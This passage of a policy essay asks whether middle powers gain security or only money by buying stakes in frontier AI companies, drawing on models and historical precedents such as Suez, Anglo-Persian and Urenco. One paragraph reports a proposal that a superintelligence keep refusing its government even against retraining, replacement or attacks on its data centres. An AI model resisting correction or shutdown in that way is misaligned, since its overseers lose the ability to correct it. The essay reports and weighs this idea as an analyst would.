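In that case dividends hardly matter to B's security, since they add only 0.2 percentage points if A helps. They add 12 points if A does not, so B's spending on arms mostly insures it against being abandoned.

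Middle powers seem to be betting on A. Japan, South Korea and the EU have all joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for cooperation on chips, minerals and energy. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*, they joined despite rapidly growing doubts about American trustworthiness, because they have built no comparable framework of their own. The EU joined in late June 2026, the same month Washington cut the EU's cybersecurity agency off from Mythos 5.

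### If defence is cheaper than attack

Suppose each unit of B's strength counts for five of A's when B is defending its own territory. If that was already true before AI, B's chance falls from 56% to 20%. B is safer than in the original example at every stage, but it still loses most of its security. If AI creates the advantage instead, for instance by finding and fixing software flaws faster than attackers can exploit them, B stays at 20%.

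Nuclear weapons are a more extreme case. A country that can certainly destroy several of an attacker's cities may not care much whether the attacker has four times its strength or forty. Money spent on missile submarines would then buy security regardless of what the other side spent. Forethought therefore advises middle powers to keep their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, although very few of them have it. This deterrent would stop working if A's AI systems could track the submarines or shoot down nearly every missile.

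Forethought's essay proposes, as a fallback, that the United States build superintelligence that refuses to help it crush other countries. If that worked, a country's relative strength would matter far less, but shareholders couldn't buy such a guarantee with any amount of money. The AI would have to keep refusing even if the American government tried to retrain it, replace it or bomb its data centres, and the essay admits that this might seem insane to the United States.

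### Ten solar systems

Even a tiny stake might be enough to satisfy wants that aren't positional. Bostrom considers futures in which AI lets civilisation spread through space and use the resources of many galaxies. Someone could satisfy most such wants many times over with either 1,000 galaxies or "a paltry 10 solar systems".

Bostrom adds that this might not require any investment. If one slightly generous person owned 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1% of them, everyone alive could have ten solar systems. The arithmetic is about right, since that person would be giving away one galaxy, and if it had 100 billion stars, there would be about 12 for each of eight billion people. Governments could do something similar by spending a fraction of one per cent of their national income on foreign aid.

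The premise of this argument largely removes the reason to buy shares. If the gains are that large and anyone with a fortune is even slightly generous, people who own no shares will be fine too. Shares matter more if the gains are big but not astronomical, or if the winners are stingy. Bostrom takes both possibilities seriously, and also accepts that many people and states have positional wants that no amount of resources would satisfy.

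Bostrom concedes that shares would not guarantee a rival's geostrategic position. He thinks China might build its own AGI even if it held large stakes in American AI companies and was reasonably confident that the United States would respect them, because it would worry about its national security and about depending on another country's technology. If China would spend a fortune on its own project while expecting its shares to pay out in full, it evidently wants something that the payments can't buy.

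*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a deal in which the United States and China agree, before either knows who will win the race to superintelligence, that the winner will share the benefits and respect the loser's sovereignty. Both should prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources to a 20% chance of getting everything. Once one side had won, it would have no reason to agree. Shares resemble the part of this deal that covers benefits, but they include no promise about sovereignty.

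### Whether money will buy more after AGI

There is a good argument that money will matter more after AGI than it does now, at least to those who have it, although OpenAI once warned investors that it was hard to know what role money would play then.

Today rich people and governments often struggle to turn money into results, because they can't easily identify or hire the most talented people. Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, started two years before SpaceX and had more money for most of its history, yet SpaceX is now far ahead. An AI system as good as the best engineer would be much easier to hire. Its owner could make thousands of copies, and it wouldn't turn down a job to work on something else. Anyone who could pay for the computing power would get the same level of talent.

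If AI took over most jobs, most people would lose their main source of income and bargaining power. It would be much harder to start with nothing and become rich or influential, so whoever already owned capital might keep their lead indefinitely. On this view, a country should buy shares now, because it won't be able to earn a stake later.

This is a strong reason for a country with little capital to want some, but "capital" here includes factories, power stations and data centres as well as financial claims. A Belgian shareholder can use dividends to hire the AI star researcher only if someone will rent it to Belgians. The host state can hire it too, and has far more money. If everyone's capital becomes ten times as productive, people in a country with 1% of the world's capital will live much better, but the country's share will still be 1%.

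The argument is more convincing as a case for protecting the budget. Governments tax wages more heavily than capital. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Leicht guessed that when income moves from workers to AI systems and their owners, the state loses perhaps half or more of the tax on it. By that estimate, a country that raises $400 billion a year by taxing work would lose $50 billion or more a year if a quarter of that income moved. Dividends could replace some of this, but replacing $50 billion would take $1.25 trillion of shares paying 4% a year. Leicht doubts that stakes in AI companies could pay for disruption on this scale, because even if those companies grew tenfold, the rest of the economy would still be much larger.

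### When the insurance pays

Insurance is worth buying if it pays when the owner is in trouble, even if it loses money on average. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, models AI shares in this way. (Apart from the preface, AI agents wrote the paper from Chen's outline.) In the main example, a sudden advance in AI raises total consumption by half but also halves the typical household's share of it. The household's consumption therefore falls by a quarter:

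1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

AI companies' share of all dividends meanwhile rises from 15% to 32%. Total dividends also grow by half, so AI companies' dividends become 3.2 times as large. A household that owns AI shares gets this extra money just when it has lost other income.

Investors who understand this will pay extra for the shares. In Chen's model, if the chance of such an event is 1% a year, AI shares have roughly twice the price-to-dividend ratio of other shares. A country that buys now may therefore be paying a high premium for its insurance. That insurance is also incomplete, because much of the gain could go to founders' private stakes or to companies that don't exist yet.

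Chen's household only loses money, whereas a country can also lose security. The table compares what a 1% stake might pay a country in four outcomes, with invented figures:

| Outcome | Yearly payout to the country | What the country most needs |
|---|---|---|
| Several AI companies compete | $1 billion | Little, because AI is cheap |
| One company has a profitable monopoly | $30 billion | Money to replace lost wages and taxes |
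| The host state directs the work | $0.3 billion | Access to the technology, or protection from it |
| The host state gains a decisive advantage | Whatever the host state allows | Protection from the host state |

The small payout from the shares under competition is not a concern. AI companies keep little of the value they create in that case because most of it goes to their customers, including the country's own firms and hospitals. The shares work like insurance, and the loss they insure against has not happened.

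Shares do best under a monopoly, and this is the outcome for which a finance ministry should want them. The country's firms pay high prices for AI, many of its workers lose their jobs, and the profits go abroad. If this costs the country $40 billion a year, the dividends from its shares cover three-quarters of the loss.

When the state directs the work, the company might spend $300 billion a year on it and earn a 10% fee. A country that owns 1% of the company would then get $300 million, while it may need to spend many billions on its defences. If the state does the work in its own laboratories, shareholders don't get the fee.

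If the host state gains a decisive advantage, the payout could be enormous or nothing, depending on whether that state expropriates the shares. A country that holds shares as insurance against the host state therefore depends on that same state to let it be paid. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that such an advantage could turn international relations from anarchy, where no state has authority over the others, into a hierarchy. A country near the bottom might be very comfortable, but it couldn't use its dividends to buy weapons that the state at the top didn't want it to have.

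Shares in a frontier AI company therefore insure a country fairly well against becoming poor because of AI, but badly against becoming strategically weak, and they pay out least reliably when the country is weakest.

### The same money spent at home

Leicht thinks a middle power should look for its stake in the physical supply chain. If an AI system designs a cancer drug, people still have to test the drug and a plant has to make it, and the same is true of robots and military equipment. Europe, Japan and South Korea are already good at much of this work. Chatham House similarly suggests that countries with industrial strengths should try to become indispensable in one part of the AI supply chain.

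A country with $20 billion to invest could buy about 1.3% of Anthropic at its offering price. If it spent the money on electricity and grid connections instead, it could attract data centres that American companies would pay for themselves. Leicht thinks a country that could offer a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years could probably get guaranteed commercial access to frontier models in return. The AI company would then have a reason to lobby Washington against restrictions that hurt that country. If the country bought the chips as well, it would get far less capacity for its money, but nobody could stop it from running an open-weight model on them.

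Factories are a slower and riskier investment. Leicht imagines a robot plant full of sensors, connected to a frontier model that keeps suggesting improvements and learning from the results. Such a plant might be almost as hard to build as the model, so its owner could demand a good part of the profit. American investors may see the plants' value before the current owners do. In Leicht's example, Jeff Bezos's new company, Prometheus, might offer a few billion dollars for a manufacturer that its owners value at a few hundred million. A government that wants to keep such assets should screen foreign takeovers now, which costs almost nothing compared with buying shares.

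A country could also spend the money on adoption, which means getting hospitals, ministries and firms to use AI well. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) describes adoption as the race that middle powers can compete in and even lead. Adoption doesn't require them to own any part of the technology.

In the earlier model, dividends add to B's strength, while domestic industry and adoption can raise the multiplier that AI applies to it. If industry and adoption let B get half as much out of AI as A does, B's chance is 11%, more than twice its chance with dividends alone. The gain depends on B having an AI model to use, but B would still have its power stations, factories and trained staff if the United States stopped cooperating.

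Industrial leverage can also disappear. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, which responded by building up its own suppliers, according to the Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge. A United States with very capable AI could replace a foreign supplier much faster. Leicht accepts that it might rebuild foreign factories at home, and that it could cut off an ally with far less harm to itself than the ally could inflict in return. Governments have also often spent billions on industries that never became competitive, and a failed robot plant is much harder to sell than a share.

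Leicht thinks a middle power could be certain of keeping up only by investing in a frontier model of its own. Leicht estimates that a coalition would need about $500 billion over four years, plus at least $100 billion for every six months of delay. The $20 billion would cover 4% of the $500 billion. The coalition would also need around three million advanced American chips and, at first, probably American coding tools. Leicht compares the project to a warplane, which a state buys without expecting to earn the money back. For now, Leicht prefers cooperation with the United States and doubts that the coalition will ever form.

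### Why a country might hold shares anyway

AI shares can still be worth buying. Most government spending goes on things whose value doesn't depend on having more than other countries, and a country that has become weaker would still rather be rich than poor. Shares are also easy to buy and sell. A finance ministry can build up a stake in a few weeks, whereas a power station takes years to build.

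Shares also complement industrial investment because the two tend to fail in different circumstances, which is a better reason to hold AI shares than any hope of keeping up militarily. If many companies sell similar AI models, their profits are thin and the owners of good factories do well. If one company has a monopoly, it can squeeze the factories' profits, and its shareholders do well. Suppose whichever asset does well triples in value and the other halves. A country that puts all $20 billion into factories ends up with either $60 billion or $10 billion, while one that splits the money equally between factories and shares ends up with $35 billion in both cases.

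The stake doesn't need to be separate from the country's other investments. Leicht calls buying AI equity "a sovereign wealth fund with extra steps", and a badly diversified one if it holds nothing else. Leicht prefers a fund that owns the broader stock market, with some AI companies as a hedge. Such a fund also gives the government less reason to go easy on AI companies. Leicht worries that American public stakes would encourage such leniency, since any rule that hurt the companies would also hurt the fund. A foreign regulator whose treasury held 5% of Anthropic could face the same temptation.

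Shares might also make the transition more peaceful. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, scholars since Thucydides have seen uneven growth, and the shifts in power it causes, as a cause of war. Bostrom hopes that a visible stake would reassure rival states and make them less likely to do something desperate. It probably would reassure a government that mainly feared missing out on the wealth. But a government that feared domination would still see its chance of resisting fall from 20% to 5%, and might act before the fall was complete.

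## What past shareholders in strategic technologies received

Governments have bought into strategic technologies before. Britain bought shares in the Suez Canal in 1875 and a majority of the Anglo-Persian Oil Company in 1914. In the 1960s and 1970s, America's allies joined the satellite consortium Intelsat, Iran invested in the French uranium company Eurodif, and Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set up their own uranium company, Urenco. Some of these shareholders made large profits, but what they received besides money varied widely.

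These five cases aren't a representative sample. Most are well known because a government wanted more than dividends from its stake and ran into trouble, so they don't show how often that happens. They probably also make state investment look more profitable than it usually is. In a 1922 parliamentary debate on Anglo-Persian, one member congratulated the government on its "only successful financial investment" and complained about two others, British Dyes and British Cellulose (Hansard, 1922).

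### Britain's shares in the Suez Canal

A French-led private company built the Suez Canal across Egypt and opened it in 1869. Britain had tried to obstruct the project, but by 1874 British ships made up nearly three-quarters of the canal's traffic.

In November 1875 Egypt's ruler, the Khedive Isma'il, badly needed cash, and the British prime minister, Benjamin Disraeli, bought all his shares in the Suez Canal Company with money from the Rothschild bank. Britain got 176,602 of the company's 400,000 shares, or 44%, for £3,976,582 plus a 2.5% commission for the bank. Isma'il had already signed away the dividends on these shares until 1894, so until then he paid Britain interest of about 5% a year on the purchase price.

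The shares were a very good investment. By January 1910 Britain had received £3.6 million in interest and £13.7 million in dividends, according to Hansard (1910). Another answer in Hansard (1910) puts the shares' market value that March at £35.3 million. These figures imply a return of roughly 10% a year for 34 years, when British government bonds paid about 3%. In the mid-1930s, one year's dividend was still about half of what Britain had paid for the shares.

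The British government owned 44% of the Suez Canal Company but had much less say in how the canal was run than that stake suggests. No shareholder could cast more than ten votes, however many shares it owned, according to Hansard's *Suez Canal Company*. The government had only three directors on a board with a French majority. In 1883, when the British army was already in Egypt, British shipowners who used the canal threatened to build a second one. The company agreed to lower its tolls and give British business seven more board seats, which was more than the government had as a shareholder.

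Parliament debated Britain's purchase of Suez Canal shares in February 1876. Critics objected that in a war Britain would have to use force to keep the canal open, whether or not it owned shares. The Chancellor, Stafford Northcote, answered that he was thinking of peacetime. In Hansard's *Supply the Suez Canal Shares*, he gives the example of troops on their way to put down a rebellion at Red River, in Canada, who found a canal closed to them because it was under foreign influence. Someone evidently called out that owning shares would not have prevented the closure, and Northcote promised to address the objection later.

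Northcote's own evidence showed how much Britain had gained from the canal before it owned any shares. Troopships could make ten voyages to or from India each season instead of eight. When the head of the canal company, Ferdinand de Lesseps, tried to charge higher tolls than the maritime powers had agreed, Britain got the Ottoman government and the Khedive to overrule him. Northcote's best argument for owning part of the company was probably that Britain shouldn't have to call in other governments every time there was a dispute.

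By 1882 Britain was the Suez Canal Company's largest shareholder, but it still had to take the canal by force. It sent an army to Egypt that year to put down a nationalist revolt, and newspapers reported that the company's president, Ferdinand de Lesseps, had stopped British troops from landing at Port Said, at the canal's northern end. On 1 August a minister confirmed to Parliament that the government had received an official complaint about de Lesseps's conduct (Hansard). British forces occupied the canal on 20 August, according to despatches in The London Gazette.

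British troops stayed in Egypt for more than 70 years. In both world wars, Britain kept the Suez Canal open to its own ships and closed to enemy ships, which it could not have done through a shareholder vote. The last British troops left in mid-1956, and within weeks President Nasser nationalised the Suez Canal Company. Britain and France invaded Egypt to retake the canal, but American pressure forced them to withdraw.

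The British government's shares in the Suez Canal Company still had value after Britain lost control of the canal. They were worth about £29 million on the day before nationalisation (Hansard, 1957) and about £16 million two years later (Hansard, 1958). Shareholders recovered a good part of their money because the company still had assets outside Egypt and Egypt agreed to pay compensation.

### Anglo-Persian Oil and the navy's fuel

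In 1914 the Royal Navy was switching from coal to oil, but Britain produced almost no oil. Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, asked Parliament to buy control of Anglo-Persian, a British company with the right to drill across a huge area of Persia (now Iran). Churchill wanted to keep Shell from taking over the company and to control the price of the navy's fuel, according to Papers Past's *Persian Oilfields*.

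The government agreed to invest £2.2 million, nearly all of it in ordinary shares, which gave it just over half of the company. The Spectator (1914) describes two further protections that the government negotiated. Two government directors could veto any board decision, and the Admiralty signed a separate contract for oil over a term of years at favourable prices, which it kept secret. Churchill explained in Hansard's *Persian Oil Fields* that deliveries under the contract would rise over the first three years and that the Admiralty had an option to take more.

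The Treasury privately assured the company in a letter that it would use the veto only on matters of general policy. These included foreign, naval and military questions, any sale of the company, and sales of oil to foreigners that might endanger the navy's supply. The letter became public in 1929, when some people wanted the government to make the company lower its petrol prices. The prime minister cited the assurance and took no action (Hansard 1929), so the veto protected the navy's contract but did not get British motorists cheaper petrol.

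The investment paid about as well as Suez. The government had invested about £5.2 million by the early 1920s. Its holding was worth about £32.8 million in March 1929 (Hansard (1929)), and by December 1937 it had received £16.0 million in interest and dividends (Hansard (1937)). A member of Parliament claimed in Hansard's *Oil Supplies* that control of the company had also saved the navy £7.5 million during the First World War, a figure the minister who replied neither confirmed nor disputed. If the figure is right, the navy saved more than three times the government's initial investment within a few years.

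But the contract was useful only if somebody could get the oil out of Persia. During the war, British forces guarded the oilfields. The Admiralty told the War Office in a letter (Qatar Digital Library, *File 3516/1914*) that it regarded the oilfields' safety as "a national interest of the very highest importance".

Britain lost the oilfields when it could no longer use force so freely. In March 1951 it warned Iran that the company's agreement was valid until 1993 and that Iran couldn't set it aside on its own, according to The Mossadegh Project's *The Annual Register*. Iran nationalised the industry anyway, but offered to deposit up to a quarter of the oil income, after production costs, in a bank to cover the company's claims. British and American intelligence services helped organise a coup in 1953, after which the company returned as a 40% partner in a group of Western oil companies.

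Britain kept its shares in the company, by then called British Petroleum, but without the old contract the shares were not much help in an emergency. During the 1973 oil crisis, the government still owned 48.2% and had two directors, according to Hansard's *Companies Government Participation*. The prime minister, Edward Heath, asked the company to put British customers first. Its chairman refused to break contracts with other countries unless the government ordered it in writing, and Heath didn't give the order.

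Anglo-Persian still gives the most support of the five cases for buying shares in an AI company. The British government put new money directly into a company that needed it and got the fuel contract as part of the deal. A middle power could attempt the same with an AI company that was short of cash. But Anglo-Persian was based in Britain, so the government could have passed a law if the directors had ignored its veto. It also had the troops to guard the wells. A foreign government that invests in Anthropic has neither advantage.

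### Intelsat and the missing rockets

Intelsat differed from the start by basing its members' shares on their expected use of the satellites. In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia agreed to jointly own a global system of communications satellites. Each member contributed capital in proportion to its expected use, which the members estimated from international telephone traffic. Countries that planned to use the satellites therefore didn't have to buy shares in the hope of being allowed to use them.

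Intelsat's members got satellite service, a return on their capital, free access to its inventions and technical data, and the right to own ground stations. They could also win manufacturing contracts in proportion to their investment, but only if their price and quality were competitive.

The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%. An American private company, Comsat, managed the system. Important decisions needed another 12.5% of the votes besides the American ones, although for some of them this fell to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Japan and Australia had exactly 8.5% between them, so the Europeans could delay those decisions but not block them for ever. (MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" borrows from these rules.)

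In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue that this arrangement served both the United States and its partners better than the United States acting alone would have. The US had the technology and money to build the system alone, and nobody was pressing it to share. It shared the system because it wanted a victory over the Soviet Union in the competition for influence in poorer countries. It also expected that, if it did nothing, the telephone company AT&T would build a private monopoly serving mainly rich countries.

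The plan largely worked. Intelsat covered the whole world by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing, and had a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade. The Soviet Union's rival system started in 1971 and stayed small.

The allies gained too. European governments had considered threatening to build their own system, but realised they didn't have the technology. As members they got access to the American technology and a say in how Intelsat ran the satellites, and in practice the members made most decisions unanimously. Their position improved under a permanent agreement that took effect in 1973, which capped the American vote at 40% and required Comsat to hand over management by 1979.

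This is a convincing case that Intelsat was better for the allies than an American monopoly, but less convincing evidence that membership gave them strategic independence, because they still had to buy most of the hardware and all of the launches from the United States. Suppliers outside the United States got none of the work on the first Intelsat satellite, 3% on the second generation and 6% on the third, according to the CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (1970). Their share rose to between 28% and 37% on the fourth generation. The CIA thought this was at least partly because France and West Germany had begun to build up their own satellite industry.

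That effort centred on Symphonie, a pair of communications satellites that the two countries agreed in June 1967 to build. Both countries were founding members of Intelsat. By 1970 the cost of the satellites had grown from $40 million to almost $130 million, and the European rocket meant to launch them kept failing. In 1968 the two governments asked NASA to launch the satellites.

In 1965, the year after Intelsat was created, the United States decided not to give other countries help that would significantly encourage rival satellite systems. It relaxed this policy somewhat in 1967 but still wanted strict conditions. According to a declassified paper in the National Archives, no country could set up a regional system without launch services, so launch services were "the one area" where the United States could protect its commitments to Intelsat. NASA replied to France and West Germany that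 it would launch the Symphonie satellites for a fee if they agreed that the satellites were experimental. Any later commercial use would have to follow Intelsat's rules.

The Europeans took this as a refusal to launch a commercial competitor. They waited for their own rocket instead, but it failed again in 1971 and its sponsors cancelled it in 1973. In June 1974 France and West Germany accepted the American conditions, and American rockets launched both satellites within about a year.

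Intelsat's careful voting rules did not help the two members here, because the rules applied to decisions inside Intelsat and the US government owned the rockets. The voting rules in a jointly owned AI company could be just as useless if the United States kept control of the chips or the data centres.

The American policy also hurt the United States. The dispute was one reason European governments decided in 1973 to build a new rocket, Ariane, which later won most of the world's commercial launch business. But Ariane didn't fly until the end of 1979, more than ten years after the request for a Symphonie launch.

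### Iran's tenth of a uranium plant

Nuclear power stations mostly run on enriched uranium, and the plants that enrich it can also make material for bombs. Eurodif let several countries pay for an enrichment plant while only France ran it and knew how it worked. Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* notes that this kept dangerous technology from spreading. The arrangement also left the other partners without the information they needed to judge decisions about the plant, such as whether to invest in new technology.

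In 1974 the Shah of Iran lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion to build it. The loan entitled Iran to buy 10% of the uranium that the plant enriched. Iran also owned 40% of a holding company, Sofidif, which in turn owned 25% of Eurodif, according to FAS's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*. That made Iran's indirect stake

0.40 × 0.25 = 10%

In 1977 Iran paid another $180 million in advance for enrichment.

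The plant began operating in 1979, the year of Iran's Islamic Revolution. The new government had no interest in nuclear power at first, so it cancelled the agreement and stopped its payments. Iran then demanded its $1 billion back with interest, and France replied that Iran owed money for the services it had cancelled. French companies went to court to seize the loan repayments due to Iran, according to *Islamic Republic of Iran and Others v. Société Eurodif and Others*, a case report Cambridge University Press put online in 2021.

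The two sides settled at the end of 1991. Iran got back $1.6 billion, and the French companies also received compensation. If all of Iran's money had arrived in 1991, Iran would have earned about 2.8% a year on the loan. American prices had risen to about 2.8 times their 1974 level by then, so the $1.6 billion bought roughly two-fifths less than the original $1 billion would have bought in 1974.

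Iran never got any uranium. By 1991 it had changed its mind about nuclear power and asked for the fuel under the old contract. France refused, saying the contract had expired in 1990. According to the Washington Institute, Iranian officials still blame the refusal on American pressure and cite the episode as a reason for enriching uranium at home.

Iran broke the agreement first, so this was not simply a case of a host state cheating a shareholder. The period after the settlement is more relevant to someone buying AI shares, because Iran still held its stake through Sofidif, but only as an ordinary financial stake in a strategic company. According to what appears to be an official French statement, reposted by the Arabic news site Akhbarboom, Sofidif could take part in Eurodif's supervisory board and receive its share of the dividends, but Iran had no access to the technology and no right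 to take enriched uranium.

### Urenco's three countries

Urenco does the same work as Eurodif under a very different arrangement. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had each been developing centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed. In 1970 they signed the Treaty of Almelo, which combined their efforts and put a committee of the three governments in charge of sensitive matters such as who else could have the technology. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of the company, and two German power companies share the remaining third.

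Each of Urenco's three partners got its third of the company by contributing research and helping to pay for the plants, not by buying shares on a market, so there is no purchase price to compare with the £4 million Britain paid for its Suez Canal shares. The shares pay dividends, and each partner also got an enrichment plant on its own soil, at Capenhurst in England, Almelo in the Netherlands and, since 1985, Gronau in Germany. According to Arms Control Today, this arrangement avoided the unequal status of the partners in Eurodif.

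If the Dutch and British governments had a serious dispute, Britain would still have a plant and people who knew how to run it. It might struggle to get spare parts or new centrifuges, but its fuel supply wouldn't stop immediately. Iran had paid more than $1 billion but had neither a plant nor people who could run one.

Sharing the technology so widely also exposed it to theft. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, copied Urenco's centrifuge designs and took them home. Pakistan used them to enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. Although Pakistan never held a share in Urenco, the technology probably changed its strategic position more than it changed that of any of the three owners.

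### What the strategic benefit depended on

| Shareholder | Stake and price | Money returned | Strategic benefit | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain in the Suez Canal | 44% for £4.0 million | £17.3 million by 1910, with shares then worth £35.3 million | Control of the route until 1956 | British troops in Egypt |
| Britain in Anglo-Persian | Just over half for £2.2 million in 1914, £5.2 million in all by the early 1920s | £16.0 million by 1937 | Cheap, reliable oil for the navy | A contract, a veto, and guards at the oilfields |
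| European members of Intelsat | About 30% between them at first, paid for in proportion to use | A return on capital | Satellite service and technical data, but launches only on American terms | The founding agreement, and American control of rockets |
| Iran in Eurodif | 10% indirectly, alongside a $1 billion loan | $1.6 billion by 1991, then dividends | No uranium and no technology | Iran's cancellation, then France's refusal |
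| Britain, the Netherlands and Germany in Urenco | A third each, built up through their own research and investment | Dividends | A plant in each country | A treaty, territory and shared know-how |

Countries sometimes got the strategic benefit without owning shares, and owning shares did not guarantee it. British troopships used the Suez Canal for six years before Britain owned part of it, and Pakistan got Urenco's designs without owning any of the company. Britain still had its canal shares after Nasser took the canal, France and West Germany were members of Intelsat when NASA set its conditions, and Iran collected dividends from a plant that wouldn't sell it fuel.

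Financial returns followed share ownership much more closely than access to the technology did. Shareholders in all five cases had a claim to a financial return, although Iran waited more than a decade for its settlement and its loan lost value. Host states and courts seem more willing to pay foreigners what they are owed than to give them technology. Most exceptions occur in wartime, as with the German owners of American chemical companies in 1918.

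A defender of shares could reasonably object that the shares and the other benefits came as a package. Without the £2.2 million, Anglo-Persian might not have given the navy such a good contract, and Shell might have bought the company. The Urenco partners needed a company to pay for the plants. This suggests that a government should bargain with its investment, and it has the most leverage before it pays. Britain negotiated its fuel contract and veto along with its shares, which a fund that buys on the stock exchange can't do.

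Owning nearly half of the Suez Canal may also have given Britain a reason to send troops when somebody threatened it, and probably made intervention a little easier to defend in Parliament. But Britain already had its trade and the route to India to protect. A middle power with shares in an American AI company also can't use military force against the United States to protect its dividends.

### How AI differs

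A company can copy a trained model in minutes at almost no cost, whereas nobody can copy a canal and a power station uses up its uranium. This should make it easier to share AI on Urenco's model. Three countries would each need their own data centre, but each could run the whole model, so they wouldn't have to divide up a scarce product. Easy copying also makes the owners much more nervous about sharing. Someone who stole a model's weights could run them straight away on rented computers, whereas Khan needed years and a network of foreign suppliers to turn stolen drawings into working centrifuges.

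When a company keeps the weights and sells access online, the customer is in a weaker position than Britain was at Suez. Britain could send ships to the canal. When the US government ended foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models by letter in June 2026, foreign navies had no equivalent site to occupy.

AI also advances much faster than these earlier technologies did. Iran and France argued for twelve years, and Europe needed more than ten to get its own commercial rocket, but in both cases the technology was still useful at the end. A country that won access to a 2026 AI model in 2038 would get an obsolete one. Compensation can make up for a late payment, but not for the years in which a rival had the better model. The fast pace also helps anyone a company cuts off, if rival models catch up quickly.

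Private companies own the frontier models, whereas governments negotiated the terms of Intelsat, Eurodif and Urenco directly. Private ownership makes buying in far easier, since a Dutch pension saver could not have joined Intelsat. But a company can't make promises for its government, and it may do what that government wants, sometimes without a formal order, even if it strongly wants to supply foreign customers. In September 2026, SpaceX, Blue Origin and other American companies withdrew from a space summit in Paris after the White House intervened, according to SatNews' *U.S. Commercial Launch and Satellite Operators Withdraw from European Space Summit* (2026).

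In the 1960s the United States needed other countries to agree on radio frequencies and ground stations for satellites, but it didn't need their technology. Today it depends on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines for advanced chips. MacAskill and Hadshar think this gives allies more bargaining power than they had over satellites, though it could also slow negotiations because allies would hold out for a better deal.

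The timing may be much less favourable for AI. The Europeans accepted weak terms in 1964 because everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, and they got better terms nine years later. MacAskill and Hadshar warn that the United States may be less willing to make this kind of trade over AI if its dominance is growing. If an ally accepted weak terms now and planned to renegotiate in nine years, the United States might no longer need anything from it by then.
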